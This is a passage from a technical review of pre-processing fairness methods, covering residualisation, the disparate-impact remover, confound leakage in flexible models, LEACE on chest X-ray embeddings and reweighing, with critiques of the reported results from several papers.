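Every ratio rose above 0.8, and accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points. One likely reason accuracy fell so little is that many of the changed decisions concern people near the cut-off, who are about as likely to have one outcome as the other. Reversing their decisions therefore creates few extra errors.

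For the fourth row, Komiyama and Shimao deleted every COMPAS feature whose correlation with re-offending was above 0.3. The ordinary model became less accurate, and its ratio fell from 0.59 to 0.19 because, without its best predictors, it relied more heavily on whatever information about sex it had. Deleting features to reduce disparity can therefore increase it. Residualisation gave almost the same ratio with or without the deleted features.

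For these results, Komiyama and Shimao rescaled the residuals and dropped some features, as well as residualising. They did not report results without these extra steps, so the table cannot show how well Fairlearn's Correlation Remover, which omits them, would have done.

The "before" figures may also be a poor measure of what deleting the protected attribute achieves. Komiyama and Shimao also ran a test in which they replaced each numerical feature with the person's rank within their group. Each group then has almost the same average rank on every feature, so a linear regression that used only the ranks would have almost no gap in mean predictions. Yet the ordinary regression still had a gap of 0.23 on Communities and Crime, and the ordinary classifier had a ratio of 0.06 on the numerical features of Adult. Either the ordinary models used the protected attribute directly, or the ranking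 was not done within groups. If the models used the attribute, the table probably overstates the advantage of residualisation over deleting the attribute.

Komiyama and Shimao divide the lower selection rate by the higher one, so readers can't tell from a ratio of 0.83 which group is ahead after the adjustment. For COMPAS, they also don't specify whether the ratio compares predictions that people will re-offend or predictions that they won't. If a model predicts re-offending for 40% of men and 23.6% of women, the ratio of those rates is 0.59, but the ratio for predictions of not re-offending is 60/76.4, or 0.79.

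The accuracy figures need a similar comparison with a trivial model. In German Credit, 70% of the loans are good, so approving everybody would be 70% accurate, only three points below the trained models. In the law school data, one exam result was much more common than the other, and Komiyama and Shimao resampled the training data to balance them. Always predicting the more common result might well have been more accurate than either of their models.

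### Several attributes and numerical attributes

When Komiyama and Shimao adjusted the Adult dataset for both sex and age, the selection-rate ratio for sex rose only to 0.65, compared with 0.83 when they adjusted for sex alone. Accuracy was again 82%, and the correlation between predictions and age fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

The residuals are still uncorrelated with sex after age is added to the regression, so adding age does not bring back a difference in mean scores. The remaining disparity must come from differences in the spread or shape of the scores. Komiyama and Shimao describe their rescaling only for a single binary attribute, so they may not have used it here. If they didn't, 0.65 may be a better guide than 0.83 to the effect of plain residualisation on Adult.

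They also tested numerical attributes one at a time. Adjusting for age reduced its correlation with the predictions from 0.22 to 0.07 on Adult and from 0.11 to 0.05 on German Credit, and accuracy fell by one point in each case. On Communities and Crime, where they treated a community's median income as the protected attribute, the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.04.

### Predicting crime rates

The Communities and Crime dataset is the best test of the theory because the prediction is a number, with no cut-off. Komiyama and Shimao divided the communities into two groups by the size of their Black population. The mean crime rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.35 in the 970 communities with larger Black populations and 0.13 in the other 1,024.

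| Model | Gap in mean predictions | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Residualised | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Residualised, two features left unadjusted | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The rise in error is almost exactly the amount needed for parity. If two groups of roughly equal size have average outcomes 0.22 apart and the model gives them the same average prediction, each group's predictions are off by 0.11 on average. That adds 0.11² = 0.0121 to the mean squared error, which raises its square root from 0.14 to 0.178, or 0.18 as reported. Residualisation therefore seems to have lost very little information beyond the difference between the groups. An earlier method by Calders and colleagues, which Komiyama and Shimao tested for comparison, reduced the gap to 0.01 but had an error of 0.20.

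In the third row, the percentages of divorced women and recent immigrants are treated as explanatory features. By the same calculation, a gap of 0.12 leaves each group's predictions off by 0.05, which implies an error of 0.149. The error therefore falls from 0.18 to 0.15 only because the gap is allowed to return.

Leaving just two of about a hundred features unadjusted brought back about half of the gap. In a random pair of communities, one from each group, the one with the larger Black population had the higher predicted crime rate 85% of the time under ordinary regression, 48% after full residualisation and 69% when the two explanatory features were left unadjusted. Some of that increase may reflect a real relationship between those features and crime, and some may arise because unadjusted features act as proxies for race again when the model omits the protected attribute, but the experiment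 doesn't separate the two effects.

### The disparate-impact remover

Feldman and colleagues tested their method on Adult (by sex), German Credit (by age) and the promotion exam taken by 118 firefighters (by race). They repaired the features in steps of a tenth, from no repair to full repair. They then trained a linear support vector machine on each of the first two data sets and applied the exam's original pass mark of 70% to the third. The selection-rate ratio started below 0.8 in all three data sets, and repair raised it above 0.8 in each.

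The experiments use "utility" to measure how well the features predict the outcome after repair. Utility is one minus the balanced error rate, calculated here for the outcome instead of the protected attribute, so a random guess scores 50%. On Adult, full repair reduced utility from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, it reduced utility from about 72% to 50%, so predictions from the repaired features were no better than a random guess at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

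An unstable training run seems at least as likely to explain the difference as something inherent in the data, which is what Feldman and colleagues suspect. The dataset has only 1,000 loans, and a third of them were set aside for testing. Their explanation is also hard to accept because the repair keeps everyone's rank within their own age group, so a feature that separated good older borrowers from bad ones should still do so. The groups' base rates, 73% and 58%, are close enough for a fairly accurate model to satisfy demographic parity.

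Some partial repairs pushed the ratio above 1, meaning the classifier selected a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group. Feldman and colleagues count this as unfair to the majority. More repair does not always move the ratio smoothly towards 1, so a designer has to measure it at each setting.

Feldman and colleagues also repaired the Adult dataset for two attributes together, using the four combinations of sex and race (white or non-white). The loss of utility was close to the larger of the two losses from repairing for sex alone and for race alone, rather than their sum. This looks better than Komiyama and Shimao's result for sex and age, but the measures differ. Feldman and colleagues report the average of three ratios, which compare white women, non-white men and non-white women with white men. Ratios of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.60 would average 0.83, which hides a serious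 disparity for one group.

They also checked their certificate, under which a data set counts as safe if nobody can predict the protected attribute from it accurately enough. Among the original and repaired data sets, the only ones that passed and still produced a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 were very close to the threshold. However, on some repaired versions of Adult, a naive Bayes classifier could predict sex no better than chance, while further repair continued to improve the ratio. The ratio would already have been 1 if those versions had contained no information about sex, so the classifier must have failed to detect some.

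### Why the two sets of accuracy figures are not comparable

The results for residualisation and the disparate-impact remover are not directly comparable because they use different measures. Residualisation has an ordinary accuracy of 82% on Adult and 73% on German Credit, while the disparate-impact remover has a utility of 72% and 50%. On German Credit, approving everybody gives an accuracy of 70% and a utility of 50%. On Adult, predicting a low income for everybody gives an accuracy of about 75% and a utility of 50%.

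Utility cannot be calculated from accuracy without knowing which errors the model made. Suppose two models each classify 730 of the 1,000 German loans correctly. One identifies 660 of the 700 good loans and 70 of the 300 bad ones, for a utility of 59%. The other identifies 560 good loans and 170 bad ones, for a utility of 68%. Komiyama and Shimao's 73% accuracy is consistent with either utility, so their result on German Credit may be closer to Feldman and colleagues' than it seems.

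The models were also trained with different aims. Feldman and colleagues weighted the training data so that both outcomes counted equally, which tends to raise utility and lower accuracy.

The largest difference is probably that Komiyama and Shimao kept the unordered categories, such as occupation, that Feldman and colleagues had to delete. Komiyama and Shimao point out that their 82% accuracy on Adult is higher than the 79% to 80% that Feldman and colleagues reported for a naive Bayes classifier on repaired data. But when Komiyama and Shimao used only the numerical features, their accuracy was 79%, with a ratio of 0.88. The advantage on Adult therefore seems to come from using more features rather than from adjusting the same ones better. This is still a practical advantage, since real data sets contain many unordered categories.

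### Residualisation without the extra steps

He and colleagues did not rescale the residuals, so their experiments are closer to what Fairlearn does. They mostly used logistic regression and several flexible models.

The first experiment used synthetic data with two features, two groups and two outcomes. Before the adjustment, one group made up 76.2% of the people with one predicted outcome and 36.5% of those with the other. Afterwards the shares were 62.7% and 52.9%, so the difference fell from about 40 percentage points to 10. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.1%. The adjustment removed most of the disparity but not all, even with only two features and a linear decision boundary.

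On real data, logistic regression with fully adjusted features was 84% accurate on Adult and 74% accurate on German Credit, where always predicting the more common outcome would give 75% and 71%. He and colleagues then tried to predict the protected attribute from the model's predictions. Their accuracy was 67% on Adult and 80% on German Credit, no better than always guessing the larger group. (They describe the protected attributes as age in Adult and sex in German Credit. The sizes of the larger groups suggest the reverse, since about two-thirds of the people in Adult are men and about 80% of the German borrowers are over 25.)

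This test is much too weak to establish parity when one group is large. For example, if a lender approves 64 of 80 older applicants and 10 of 20 younger ones, the selection-rate ratio is 0.50/0.80, or 0.63. But older people are the majority among both the approved and the rejected applicants, so the best guess is always "older", which is right 80% of the time. An auditor who looked only at that accuracy would find nothing wrong. He and colleagues recognise the problem, and their other measures showed that logistic regression fell short of perfect fairness on Adult. Even the weak test found a difference for two of their flexible models on Adult. The protected attribute could be predicted with 72% accuracy from a random forest's predictions and 73% from a support vector machine's.

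### Allowing a controlled amount of dependence

Full residualisation removes the difference between group means, which is more than some designers want. Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, therefore put the protected attribute back into the second stage alongside the residuals and limit the share of the variance in the predictions that it may account for. A limit of 0 gives ordinary residualisation, and a limit of 1 gives ordinary regression. On four data sets, they found that stricter limits consistently increased the error.

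Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, meet the same limit with a simpler method. They penalise only the weight on the protected attribute, and increase the penalty until the attribute's share of the variance is small enough. In a linear regression, increasing the penalty doesn't change the weights on the residuals.

In the earlier example of the employer who predicts ratings from experience, full residualisation closed a 13-point gap and added 42.25 to the mean squared error. If the employer instead lets group membership account for 5% of the variance in the predictions, the gap is 1.8 points and the added error is 31.2, about a quarter less. With Fairlearn's alpha set to 0.5, the gap was 5.8 points and the added error 16.2. The ridge penalty can produce the same gap with an added error of 13.0, because it leaves the weight on experience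 at 2 instead of letting it rise to 2.9. The drawback is that the model explicitly adds points for belonging to one group.

Scutari and colleagues compared the two approaches on five regression tasks, using 50 rounds of ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves in turn as the test set. At the strictest setting both approaches are the same model, so they had the same error. When some dependence was allowed, the ridge penalty gave a lower error on the COMPAS data, the law school data and a survey of young people's incomes. The differences on German Credit and Communities and Crime were negligible.

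They also applied the penalty to logistic regression and measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model identifies. Across all the limits they tried, the score ranged from 0.614 to 0.649 on Adult and from 0.689 to 0.703 on COMPAS. Strict limits therefore lowered the score only slightly, even though both tasks had two protected attributes. But Scutari and colleagues define fairness by how much the protected attributes contribute to the model's fit. They don't report selection rates, so we can't tell whether any of these classifiers would pass the 80% rule.

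Their most useful finding for practitioners concerns the first stage. Komiyama and colleagues had computed the residuals with a penalised regression, which shrinks the estimated group differences and so subtracts too little. For a single protected attribute, the share of the original covariance that remains is

λ / (λ + n · Var(s))

where λ is the penalty and n is the number of people. With 1,000 people in two equal groups coded 0 and 1, n · Var(s) is 250. A penalty of 1 leaves 0.4% of the covariance, but a penalty of 100 leaves 29%. Anyone who implements residualisation should use ordinary least squares for the first stage and save any penalty for the second.

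### Small samples, random splits and recorded outcomes

Several of these results come from small samples. A third of the firefighter records is only 39 people, and about 200 of the borrowers in German Credit are 25 or younger. Suppose a lender approves 60% of these younger borrowers and 75% of the others, for a ratio of 0.80. Even if all 1,000 borrowers served as test cases, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. Komiyama and Shimao's 0.81 is therefore not good evidence that a model passes the 80% rule. They averaged over 100 random splits, which reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but every split reuses the same 1,000 people.

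Researchers still use data sets like these. *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (2025) uses data on 395 pupils at a Portuguese secondary school and 5,550 Open University students, along with the same 1991 law school survey.

A random split also makes the task easier than it is in real use. The test set comes from the same population and period as the training set, so the stored group means still fit it. None of these experiments tested the adjustment on data from a later year or another place, so they measure how well it works when the population stays the same.

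All of the accuracy figures measure agreement with the recorded outcomes, which are taken as correct. In the firefighter experiment, the original pass mark defines the right answer, so the unrepaired scores are perfectly accurate. Any repair that changes who passes therefore lowers the measured accuracy, even if it picks better officers.

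## Experiments with flexible models

Decision trees, neural networks and other flexible models can use thresholds, curves and combinations of features. Residualised features can still differ between groups in all of these ways, so the good results with linear models may not carry over to flexible models. They did not carry over in several experiments, and in some of those experiments residualisation made disparities worse.

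The first sign that residualisation works less well with some classifiers came from Komiyama and Shimao's own tests. On Adult, the selection-rate ratio after residualisation was 0.83 with their ridge classifier and 0.72 with logistic regression, which was a point more accurate at 83%. On German Credit, the ratios were almost the same (0.81 with ridge and 0.80 with logistic regression). Naive Bayes classifiers, support vector machines and gradient boosting had "significantly lower" ratios than logistic regression, but the paper doesn't give the figures.

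Komiyama and Shimao attribute the lower ratio to the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, but this can't be right as it stands, because the curve never changes the order of people's scores. Both classifiers select everyone whose weighted sum is above some cut-off, so the difference must come from the weights or the cut-off. Their explanation for the other classifiers, that they are strongly non-linear, is more convincing.

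### How residualisation gives the group away

Flexible models can use group differences that were already in the data. They can also use information that residualisation adds, as in the earlier example of home ownership.

Suppose 30% of group A and 50% of group B answer yes to some question, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Subtracting each group's mean turns group A's answers into 0.7 and −0.3, and group B's into 0.5 and −0.5. From lowest to highest, the four values belong to B, A, B and A, so a decision tree with three splits, at −0.4, 0 and 0.6, identifies everyone's group. A linear model can't do this, because its score can only rise or fall steadily as the feature increases.

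A tree can separate the groups even when their means are almost equal. If the means were 0.300 and 0.301, the adjusted values would differ by only 0.001, but a tree could still split between them. The adjustment would then turn a feature that was nearly useless as a proxy into a perfect one.

Each adjusted value corresponds to one original answer from one group. A flexible model trained on these values therefore has the same information as one trained on both the original answer and the protected attribute, which the adjustment was meant to remove. In the invented example below, a lender approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay, and the two groups are the same size.

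| | Share of group | Chance of repaying | Adjusted value | Approved from original answers | Approved from adjusted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, yes | 30% | 55% | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| A, no | 70% | 30% | −0.3 | No | No |
| B, yes | 50% | 80% | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B, no | 50% | 55% | −0.5 | No | Yes |

With the original answers, the lender can't distinguish the second row from the fourth. Only 40% of the people who answered no would repay, so it rejects them all. It approves 30% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.60. A tree trained on the adjusted values can separate the two rows and approves everyone in group B, so the ratio falls to 0.30. Accuracy rises from 64% to 66.5%, so a lender who looked only at accuracy would think the adjustment had done no harm.

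### Removing the outcome itself

Medical researchers use the same formula, which they call confound regression, to remove the influence of variables such as age from their measurements. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a flexible model is then trained on the adjusted measurements.

The first experiment was an extreme case, in which the features were residualised on the outcome that the model had to predict. If this removed information about the outcome, predictions should have got worse. In one data set, from a bank, the task was to predict which customers would take out a term deposit. A decision tree with at most two levels had an AUROC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 on the adjusted ones. The adjustment barely changed the features, as the median correlation between the original and adjusted versions was 0.99.

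To test whether residualisation had removed noise and revealed a real relationship, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature's values among the customers at random, which broke any link between the features and the outcome. The tree's AUROC on the shuffled features was 0.52, about as good as chance. After residualisation it was 0.98, so the adjustment must have added information about the outcome. The journal version (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.48 and 0.99 for the same test.

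They repeated the comparison, without shuffling, on ten public data sets. Residualisation improved predictions on eight of them for decision trees, on seven for random forests and small neural networks, and on five for support vector machines with curved boundaries. Predictions from linear models got worse, as expected.

Nobody would use this procedure in practice, because adjusting a new customer's features would require knowing the outcome in advance. It also exaggerates how much leakage improves accuracy, because the leaked information here was the outcome itself. Leaked information about sex improves predictions only to the extent that sex helps to predict the outcome.

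As a test of reconstruction, though, the experiment is less extreme than it looks. Hamdan and colleagues removed the same attribute that the tree predicted, so the AUROC of 0.98 measures how well a very simple tree can recover a yes/no attribute after residualisation. The calculation is the same whether that attribute is a bank deposit or a person's sex.

### Weaker attributes

Hamdan and colleagues then simulated attributes whose correlation with the outcome ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. With a random forest, residualisation improved predictions for at least one of these strengths on five of the ten data sets. When they shuffled the features first, predictions were better than chance on nine data sets. Stronger correlations generally led to more leakage. The correlation between sex and high income in Adult is about 0.22, near the bottom of the simulated range.

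One real example is a model that diagnoses attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 features of speech recordings from 126 people. Depression often accompanies ADHD, but a useful model should not simply detect depression. Before any adjustment, a random forest had an AUROC of 0.71. Residualising on age, sex, education and a depression score raised it to 0.86, and residualising on the depression score alone raised it to 0.91. With shuffled features, the AUROC was still 0.84, so most of the apparent performance came from the adjustment. A clinic that relied on the model with an AUROC of 0.91 would be using a depression detector that needs each patient's depression score as an input.

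The depression score correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61, much more strongly than most protected attributes correlate with outcomes. The dataset also had unusually many features for such a small sample.

### Features with many possible values

The speech features were continuous, so the simple patterns that residualisation leaves in yes/no answers can't explain the leakage. Hamdan and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the distributions.

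Suppose, for example, that almost everyone in two groups earns between $20,000 and $30,000, with an average of $25,000, but 2% of group A earn $500,000. Those high earners raise group A's mean to $34,500. Subtracting each group's mean leaves ordinary members of group A with values between −$14,500 and −$4,500, and members of group B with values between −$5,000 and $5,000. The values of ordinary earners in the two groups, which were indistinguishable before the subtraction, now barely overlap.

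In one simulation, Hamdan and colleagues added a few extreme values to each group, on opposite sides. Residualisation raised the AUROC of a decision tree from 0.51 to 0.58, and the increase was similar when they tested the tree only on people without extreme values. They also found a real case in a simplified set of house prices. One group's values formed a narrow peak and the other's formed two peaks, and subtracting the means moved the narrow peak into the gap between the other group's two peaks.

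Small shifts add up over many features. Hamdan and colleagues generated random features unrelated to a random numerical outcome, then residualised them on that outcome. A random forest could then explain 23% of the outcome's variance from 100 features with a skewed distribution, but none of it from 100 normally distributed features. It isn't safe to assume that lending or court data are normally distributed, because incomes, debts and counts of previous arrests are all heavily skewed.

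### Tabular foundation models

The most direct evidence about fairness comes from Kenfack and colleagues, who tested Fairlearn's Correlation Remover with tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks trained in advance on a huge variety of tables. TabPFN and TabICL were trained on artificial tables, and TabDPT on real ones. The user gives the model a table of labelled examples together with the new cases, and it predicts the missing labels without further training. Kenfack and colleagues describe these models as competitive with boosted trees, long the standard choice for tabular data.

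The experiments used eight data sets. Five were the American Community Survey tasks, with records from Alabama. The others were German Credit, a health survey that asks about diabetes, and CelebA, in which the task is to predict from 39 descriptions of a celebrity's face whether people rated it attractive.

Reconstruction was measured by how accurately the models predicted the protected attribute from the other features. After full residualisation, TabPFN predicted it with 100% accuracy on all eight data sets, and TabICL with at least 99.9%. The table gives TabPFN's other results. The third column is for a variant that adjusts only the labelled examples, and the gaps are in percentage points.

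| Data set (attribute) | Reconstruction, original data | Reconstruction, only examples adjusted | Parity gap, original data | Parity gap, all data adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 77% | 54% | 14.2 | 26.8 |
| Employment (sex) | 64% | 53% | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Moving house (sex) | 68% | 49% | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| German Credit (age) | 73% | 38% | 5.1 | 11.8 |
| Commuting time (sex) | 76% | 54% | 9.8 | 9.8 |
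| Public health insurance (sex) | 91% | 58% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Diabetes (race) | 80% | 68% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| CelebA (sex) | 85% | 55% | 14.5 | 13.2 |

On the income task, the demographic parity gap nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.27. (The paper's text gives these figures as percentages, but its table shows that they are fractions.) The difference in true-positive rates rose from 5 to 27 percentage points. Accuracy also rose, from 80.8% to 81.4%, the same pattern as in the lending example.

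The diabetes result shows how much information about race residualisation can add. Beforehand, TabPFN's 80% accuracy was no better than always guessing the larger racial group, judging by its F1 score, but afterwards it identified everyone's race correctly.

Even so, the parity gap clearly rose on only four of the eight data sets, and one of those is German Credit, where results vary a lot between random splits. On the other four it stayed the same or fell slightly. Perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't always lead to a larger gap. Training a model to predict commuting times favours using a person's sex only if doing so improves the predictions beyond what the other features provide. On CelebA and the insurance task, most people's sex could already be predicted from the original features, so the adjustment could add less information about it.

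Partial adjustment does not solve this problem. With Fairlearn's alpha at 0.5, the yes/no answers in the earlier example would become 0.85 and −0.15 in group A and 0.75 and −0.25 in group B, ignoring a constant that Fairlearn adds to all of them. These are still four different values. When Kenfack and colleagues varied alpha on the income and moving-house tasks, the Correlation Remover sometimes did worse on fairness than no adjustment.

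### Adjusting only the training data

Kenfack and colleagues recommend adjusting the labelled examples but not the new cases. On the income task, this reduced reconstruction from 100% to 54% and made the parity gap smaller than with no adjustment.

This happens because the model learns from marks that new cases don't have. In the yes/no example, it may learn that 0.7 means group A and 0.5 means group B, but a new applicant's answer is 1. It can't learn the ordinary proxy relationships either, because residualisation has removed the differences in means from the examples. In some tests, TabPFN ended up putting nearly everyone in the same group. On CelebA it was right 55% of the time, but its F1 score was only 1%, so it almost never predicted one of the two sexes.

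The new cases still contain their original features, and a model trained on unadjusted examples could identify sex from them 77% of the time. The figure of 54% is lower because adjusting the training examples stopped this particular model from learning the connection between those features and sex, but the adjustment removed nothing from an applicant's record.

Training on residualised features and then predicting from unadjusted ones also loses residualisation's only guarantee, that a linear regression's mean predictions are equal across groups. Suppose the employer in the earlier example fits a regression to experience as adjusted by Fairlearn, then applies the model to unadjusted experience. The prediction is 2x + 2.5, the same model that Pope and Sydnor's method produces, with the same gap of 8 points. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem implies that the two methods always produce the same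 model for least-squares regression.

So for a linear model, adjusting only the training data has the same advantages as Pope and Sydnor's method, including that nobody needs to know an applicant's group at the time of the decision. But it doesn't suit a designer who chose residualisation because they think group differences in experience should not count.

No such theorem covers flexible models. They must predict from values that differ systematically from their training values, and the effect depends on the model. If group A made up three quarters of the training data in the yes/no example, Fairlearn would change group A's answers from 1 and 0 to 1.05 and 0.05, and group B's to 0.85 and −0.15. A new applicant's 1 or 0 is closer to group A's values, so a decision tree would probably treat every applicant as a member of group A. Kenfack and colleagues tested the effect on fairness only on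 the income task, so their recommendation rests on rather little evidence.

### Linear erasure and chest X-rays

LEACE applies the same formula to everyone, so it cannot add marks of this kind, but it can leave non-linear information behind. Askari and Golnari (2026) measured how much in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, using chest X-rays from 15,000 patients. Two existing neural networks, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO, turned each image into a list of several hundred numbers. Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from these lists, then trained linear models and small neural networks to recover these attributes. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of model.

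| | Linear model, before | After | Neural network, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP: sex | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| BiomedCLIP: race | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| BiomedCLIP: age | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| RAD-DINO: sex | 0.998 | 0.68 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| RAD-DINO: race | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| RAD-DINO: age | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

For sex in RAD-DINO, the erasure made almost no difference to the neural network. The linear model's 0.68 is also higher than it should be in theory. Askari and Golnari suggest this is because they fitted LEACE to individual images but tested it on each patient's average.

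Disparities in diagnosis still fell after the erasure. Askari and Golnari compared how often a diagnostic model declared ill patients healthy in different age groups. This error was more common among patients under 40 than in the largest age group, but with BiomedCLIP the erasure reduced the difference from 16.7 percentage points to 5.4, and with RAD-DINO from 13.6 points to 10.1. These diagnostic models were neural networks too, so they could have used any remaining information about age. The erasure lowered the AUROC for the diagnoses by only 0.01 to 0.02.

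Not every group benefited. Before LEACE, patients over 80 were slightly less likely than the largest group to get a false all-clear from the BiomedCLIP model, and afterwards they were slightly more likely to. The gap between Black and white patients seemed to shrink with BiomedCLIP, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure. The gap between the sexes was already close to zero, so the experiment can't show whether the remaining information about sex would do any harm. The results come from only three training runs, and the researchers fitted LEACE to the test patients as well as the others.

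In 2026 work on X-rays, He and colleagues likewise found that neither LEACE nor their own TC-LEACE stopped nonlinear attackers. They add that when the protected attribute and the diagnosis are closely linked, LEACE can make the attribute easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Possible remedies

Rounding might remove the small decimal differences that act as marks in the yes/no example, but its effect depends on when it is done. Hamdan and colleagues rounded a random feature before residualising it on a random outcome, and this created leakage. The share of variance that the model explained rose from zero to 70%, whereas the unrounded feature stayed useless. Rounding leaves a feature with only a few possible values, which makes each group's shift easy to spot.

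Rounding the residualised answers to whole numbers can undo the adjustment. With group means of 0.3 and 0.4, it gives back the original zeros and ones. In the earlier home-ownership example, with means of 0.6 and 0.2, the rounded values are 0 and −1 in one group and 1 and 0 in the other, so a 1 or a −1 still reveals a person's group.

Random noise has a similar weakness. Hamdan and colleagues started from a yes/no feature with exactly equal group means, which did not leak. They then swapped two values at random, and this tiny amount of noise raised the AUROC after residualisation to 1.00. Noise added after residualisation would blur the marks, but it has to be large compared with the distance between them, which is 0.2 in the first yes/no example. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would hide the group fairly well in a single feature, but it would also make about 16% of the answers look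 more like the opposite answer. A model with many such features could also average much of the noise away. Hamdan and colleagues did not test rounding or noise as a remedy, so the case against these remedies is partly theoretical.

Another idea is to replace the linear regression in the first stage with a flexible model. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) tried this with recordings of 231 healthy adults. After removing the influence of sex, age and education, they used a random forest to predict scores on the Trail Making Test, a timed puzzle, from 264 features of each person's speech. Removing these influences improved the predictions, which suggested leakage.

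| First stage | Variance explained, part A | Variance explained, part B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Ridge regression | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Random forest | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.00 | −0.08 |

A negative value means that the predictions were worse than giving everyone the average score. For part A with linear regression, shuffled speech features did at least as well as the real ones in a fifth of the trials, so the 0.26 is poor evidence that speech predicts anything. The low scores with tree-based first stages may mean that less information leaked, that these models removed useful information, or that they fitted the sample too closely. Kuhles and colleagues conclude that leakage is not limited to linear first stages.

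For a single binary attribute such as sex, a flexible first-stage model removes no more information about the attribute than a linear one, because both can only subtract the group means from the features.

Other methods try to remove non-linear information directly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a projection that makes the groups' distributions match, after which flexible models could do little better than guess in some settings. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the erasure more thorough but discards more of the data. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE, and proposes an alternative that removes the difference. The quadratic methods in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* all backfired in some experiments, and the paper recommends caution with them but calls LEACE reliable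 for making an attribute harder to learn. *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (2024) extends the idea behind residualisation to neural networks but does not guarantee complete protection. Even a method that removed everything could make error rates less equal, as Parikh and colleagues found.

Kenfack and colleagues had more success choosing training examples than changing them. They trained a separate model to predict the protected attribute and kept only the people whose group it could not determine with 95% confidence. On the income task, the parity gap fell from 14.2 points to 8.9 and accuracy from 80.8% to 80.1%. The gap also fell on CelebA, from 14.5 points to 10.0, but rose slightly on the insurance task. Giving both groups equal numbers of examples made almost no difference.

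A designer who combines residualisation with a flexible model can check for leakage. Hamdan and colleagues advise comparing results with and without the adjustment, and treating any improvement in accuracy from the adjustment as a warning. They also recommend repeating the test with shuffled features, although this can miss leakage that depends on how a feature is distributed within each group. In one of their simulations, residualisation raised the explained variance from 29% to 42% through leakage alone. The ordinary shuffling test missed this leakage, but shuffling the values separately within each group detected it. For fairness, a more direct check is to train a flexible model to predict the protected attribute from the adjusted features, because leaked information about sex or race can widen the gap between groups while hardly changing accuracy.

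## Comparisons with other methods on benchmark, credit and court data

Most of the experiments so far compare adjusted features with unadjusted ones, but a designer also needs to know whether another fairness method would do better. Several benchmarks compare the disparate-impact remover with alternatives, and their results range from almost no effect to second place among 17 methods. None of the large benchmarks includes linear residualisation, so the most direct evidence on it still comes from Kenfack and colleagues, who found that it widened the parity gap on half of their data sets.

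### Reweighing

The remover's usual rival is reweighing, which changes neither features nor labels. It changes only how much each training example counts. In the notation of Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, a person with protected attribute s and outcome y gets the weight

P(s) × P(y) / P(s and y)

The top of the fraction is the share of people who would have this combination if outcomes were unrelated to group membership, and the bottom is the share who actually have it. In the earlier hiring example, supervisors rated 60 of 100 recruits in group A as good and 40 of 100 in group B. Good workers in group A make up 30% of all recruits, so their weight is 0.5 × 0.5/0.3 = 0.83.

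| | Recruits | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, rated good | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Group A, rated poor | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, rated good | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, rated poor | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

After reweighing, both groups have a base rate of 50%. The effect on a model depends on the features. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B live in a certain district, and the district is a pure proxy for group, unrelated to performance within either one. Before weighting, 54% of the district's residents have good ratings, so a model would favour them. After weighting, the figure is 50%, and the district no longer helps the model predict ratings.

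Suppose that in both groups 80% of good workers and 20% of poor ones pass a skills test. Among those who pass, 80% are good workers, with or without the reweighing weights. A model that selects everyone who passes will still select 56% of group A and 44% of group B, a ratio of 0.79. Reweighing therefore leaves disparities that come from real predictors of the recorded outcome, whereas full residualisation would remove the difference in average test results.

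### The 2026 benchmark on private synthetic data

The newest comparison, *Where to Intervene?* (July 2026), tests eight fairness methods on artificial records made under differential privacy. A program measures patterns in the real data, adds random noise to the measurements and generates the artificial records from them. The noise limits any one person's influence, so changing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The paper uses twelve values of ε, from 0.05, which allows a factor of 1.05, to 20, which allows a factor of almost 500 million and so guarantees very little privacy.

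The researchers used four datasets: Adult (47,621 people), COMPAS (5,050), the Utah part of the newer income task (16,337) and 30,000 invented records with known biases. They trained boosted trees, random forests and logistic regression on the artificial records and tested them on held-out records from the original data. They repeated everything with 20 random seeds.

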